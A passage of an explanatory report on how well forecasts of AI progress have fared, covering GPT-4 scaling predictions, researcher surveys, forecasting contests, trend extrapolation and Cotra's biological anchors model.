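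OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and the researchers assumed that

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^−k

This time the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their forecasts before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the others were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

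If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least occasionally. The method therefore cannot predict when an ability will first appear, and neither can the formula that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted.

Extending the trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, when a sensible bet may have lost or a foolish one may have won. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

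OpenAI published its forecasts together with the results, so outsiders have to trust that it didn't leave out any failed forecasts. It also didn't report a forecast for GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, which was probably the result that impressed the public most. GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test takers, up from around the bottom tenth for GPT-3.5.

### Surveys of AI researchers

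In 2016 AI Impacts, which also compiled the historical record of jumps, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked them when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results, and AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. None of the tasks involves making pictures from captions, but several involve writing, music or speech. The table gives the dates by which the researchers thought four of these had an even chance of being feasible.

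| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay that would get high grades | 2026 (or 2023) | 2025 | by 2033 | Achieved in 2023, on most readings |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 (or 2026) | 2029 | by 2033 | An AI act topped a chart of country downloads in November 2025 |
| Song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | 2027 (or 2026) | 2027 | by 2028 | Unclear without a test on a particular artist's style |
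| Recording that an expert can't tell from a voice actor | 2025 (or 2026) | 2027 | by 2033 | Clones fooled ordinary listeners by 2025, but experts less often |

The 2016 survey has two sets of dates because its answers can be combined in two ways. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates in brackets are the median answers from researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do a task. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander used the medians and marvelled that the experts had predicted exactly the right year for the essay task. The averaged curves give a date three years too late.

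Both figures come from few researchers, because each saw only some of the tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 20 researchers' answers about the essay. Their median was 7 years, and the middle half ranged from 4 to 10. For the Top 40 song, the median was 10 years, and the middle half ranged from about 6 to 20.

Whether a task has been achieved is also open to argument. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, which judged all 32 tasks in February 2023, did not count the essay task as achieved. A commenter on the post had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, and it got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The post's author later thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably met the standard.

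The analysis counted 10 of the 32 tasks as achieved by that February, compared with about 9 implied by the researchers' probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29). The researchers had the overall pace about right.

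The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would become feasible first. Shuffling their dates among the tasks raised their error from 0.21 to 0.31, so they had some idea of the order. But a forecaster who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share of tasks that turned out to be feasible, would also have scored 0.21. The analysis rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which may have made their forecasts look slightly worse than they were. Writing and coding advanced faster than they had expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

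Researchers surveyed in 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had achieved earlier than they predicted and none that it had achieved on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. ChatGPT achieved five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, when the typical predictions had been between four and ten years. The researchers also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had reached the required standard in 2019.

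Alexander suspects that many forecasters picked a respectable-sounding number of years instead of working out a date. Someone who extends a trend should name roughly the same year whenever they are asked, unless there is news, while someone who always says "in about ten years" names a later year each time. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the first method would shift a forecast by about zero years and the second by six. The median shift was three years later. Always giving the same number of years worked in 2016, when moderately difficult tasks were five to ten years away, but by 2022 those tasks were months away and the same answers were badly wrong.

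Answers also depended on how the question was worded, which suggests that few respondents had a trend in mind. In a 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of 10 years. Others were asked how likely this was within 10 years, and their median answer was 27.5%.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed these views only slightly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. For the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey, the predicted dates were one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. The respondents' combined estimate was that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, or about 2050. Two and a half years after the survey, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946.

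Respondents to the same survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Because the form of the question changed the forecasts this much, an expert's surprise at a new model is weak evidence that the model broke a trend.

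### Contests and bets

Forecasters in contests answer more precise questions and are rewarded for accuracy. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sponsored a contest to predict language models' scores on two tests. The best score at the time was 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected modest gains within a year and much larger ones by 2025.

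A few months later, Christiano and Yudkowsky estimated the probability that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) answered similar questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
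| August 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
| August 2021 | Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022 | 67.6% |
| Late 2021 | Christiano | About 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky | At least 16% chance | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Subject experts | 8.6% chance | Gold in July 2025 |

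The MATH forecast was the furthest off. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on the last day of the period, a level the forecasters had not expected until around June 2025. Steinhardt had thought even the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the forecast.

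At the 2025 olympiad, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky, who expects sudden jumps, had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano did. A twofold difference is only weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, since someone who had thought the two equally credible would now favour him by two to one. Christiano's low figure also doesn't follow from a belief in smooth progress, because predicting when models will win gold requires knowing how far they are from it and how fast they are improving.

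The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored its early questions in 2025. On three tests of language models and the olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to results as good as those that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. The four questions were far from independent, because the same general improvement in models raised every score. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of all four results happening if the questions were independent, but with this dependence the chance could have been as high as 1 in 43, their probability for olympiad gold alone. The same participants had been too optimistic about climate technologies such as green hydrogen, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI.

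Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also found AI harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, that compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 points on those about AI, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

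A more recent panel did better. At the end of 2024, several hundred people answered an AI Digest survey about the year ahead. Results available in early 2026 showed that the typical forecasts of test scores had been fairly close, but AI companies' revenue had grown much faster than expected. These forecasters looked only a year ahead and had already seen the first reasoning models.

### A straight line drawn in September 2024

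Extending a line through past results would have worked better than most of these human forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the ECI, tested what that method would have predicted at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. A straight line through the record-breaking models up to then falls slightly below the best models of the following year. The researchers chose that date as the hardest test for the method, and reasoning models set every later record in their data.

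Nobody made this forecast, because the scale did not exist in 2024, but it shows that a change of slope causes little error in the short run. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. A forecaster who knew only the old slope would be about six months of progress behind after one year and about a year and a half behind after three.

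Forecasters also need time to notice that the rate of progress has changed. The researchers simulated test scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. A cautious forecaster would have waited for more data while the forecast's error kept growing.

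Epoch AI's own trend line has since also underestimated progress, by about five months when Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

### The biological anchors model

The best-known long-range forecast of this period is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. It estimated how much computation an AI would need to match people, using several comparisons with biology. One was the processing done by a human brain, and another was all the processing in animal brains over the course of evolution. It then projected "effective compute", which is the number of operations available multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The time left is

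years = ln(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Cotra's central estimate was in the 2050s, which Alexander considers about 20 years too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he argues that she was right about most of the difficult things, including the boom in spending on data centres, and that most of the error came from her assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200% a year, or threefold.

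Cotra had based the estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That compute halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this, reasoning that researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task more easily than on a general one. Cotra warned that this part of the model had received the least work. By 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones.

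With the lower rate, effective compute was forecast to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it has grown 10.7-fold a year. Closing a trillionfold gap would take 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. Without Cotra's downward adjustment, the forecast would have been about 18 years, so the choice of study mattered more than the adjustment.

An early critic, nostalgebraist, pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended mainly on one or two inputs, and called algorithmic progress a weak one. Marius Hobbhahn thought Cotra should have used a range of values for such inputs instead of a single number. A range would have made an early date look less improbable. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

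Nobody can score the forecast properly yet, because no AI matches people at everything. Alexander calls it 20 years too late based on newer forecasts, which may also be wrong. The threefold figure is also disputed, since estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. But Alexander describes an error in the size of one trend, whereas Yudkowsky had objected that some new method would make such calculations irrelevant. Alexander sees no shift that large so far, and the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 seems to him too small to count.

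### Why the forecasts missed

Progress sped up in 2024, which can explain part of the surprise when reasoning models won olympiad gold, but not several of the worst misses, which came earlier. Minerva beat the MATH forecast in June 2022, and ChatGPT outpaced the 2022 survey's predictions that November. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU by March 2023, eighteen months before the first reasoning model.

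Some forecasters extended a trend that was a poor guide to what they wanted to know. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the MATH benchmark in 2021, they found that accuracy rose only slightly with model size and calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% the next year with 540 billion parameters, about 10^23 times fewer. The extrapolation assumed that developers would change only model size. It also fitted a straight line to scores near zero, where an S-shaped curve is flattest, and so missed the steep rise that follows.

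In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation works well for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, he argues, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to imagine a slightly better version of existing systems.

Erdil gives several examples. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could spell out in rules, shortly before neural networks, which learn from examples, overtook that approach. By the late 2010s, those networks were mostly used for classification and prediction, and an influential book described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction; generative models followed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention answering questions, making images, programming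 or mathematics.

Erdil's most recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu combined an estimate that language models could affect 20% of work with another that automation would be worth its cost in 23% of those cases. That leaves 4.6% of work, on which total costs would fall by about 15%. Erdil thinks the result is reasonable for a technology no better than a cheaper, more polished version of current language models. But the calculation leaves out work that AI learns to do later, from which he expects most of the economic gains.

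To forecast abilities that do not yet exist, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that they are possible and suggests how much computation they take. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power, and on most tasks enough data, to match what a person uses in 30 years of life. They still lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He supposes that finding one could take anywhere from the total compute spent so far, perhaps 10^30 FLOP, to 10^45 FLOP, a generous limit on what evolution could have used. If success is equally likely at each tenfold step in that range, a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true figure is probably higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

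This approach avoids the mistake of assuming that future systems will resemble present ones, but it has hardly any track record. Erdil's main precedent is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 combined an estimate of the brain's speed with the falling price of computation and predicted human-level AI for 2029, which is still in the future. Cotra's model was based on similar reasoning about the brain, and one poorly measured input could shift its forecast by a decade or more.
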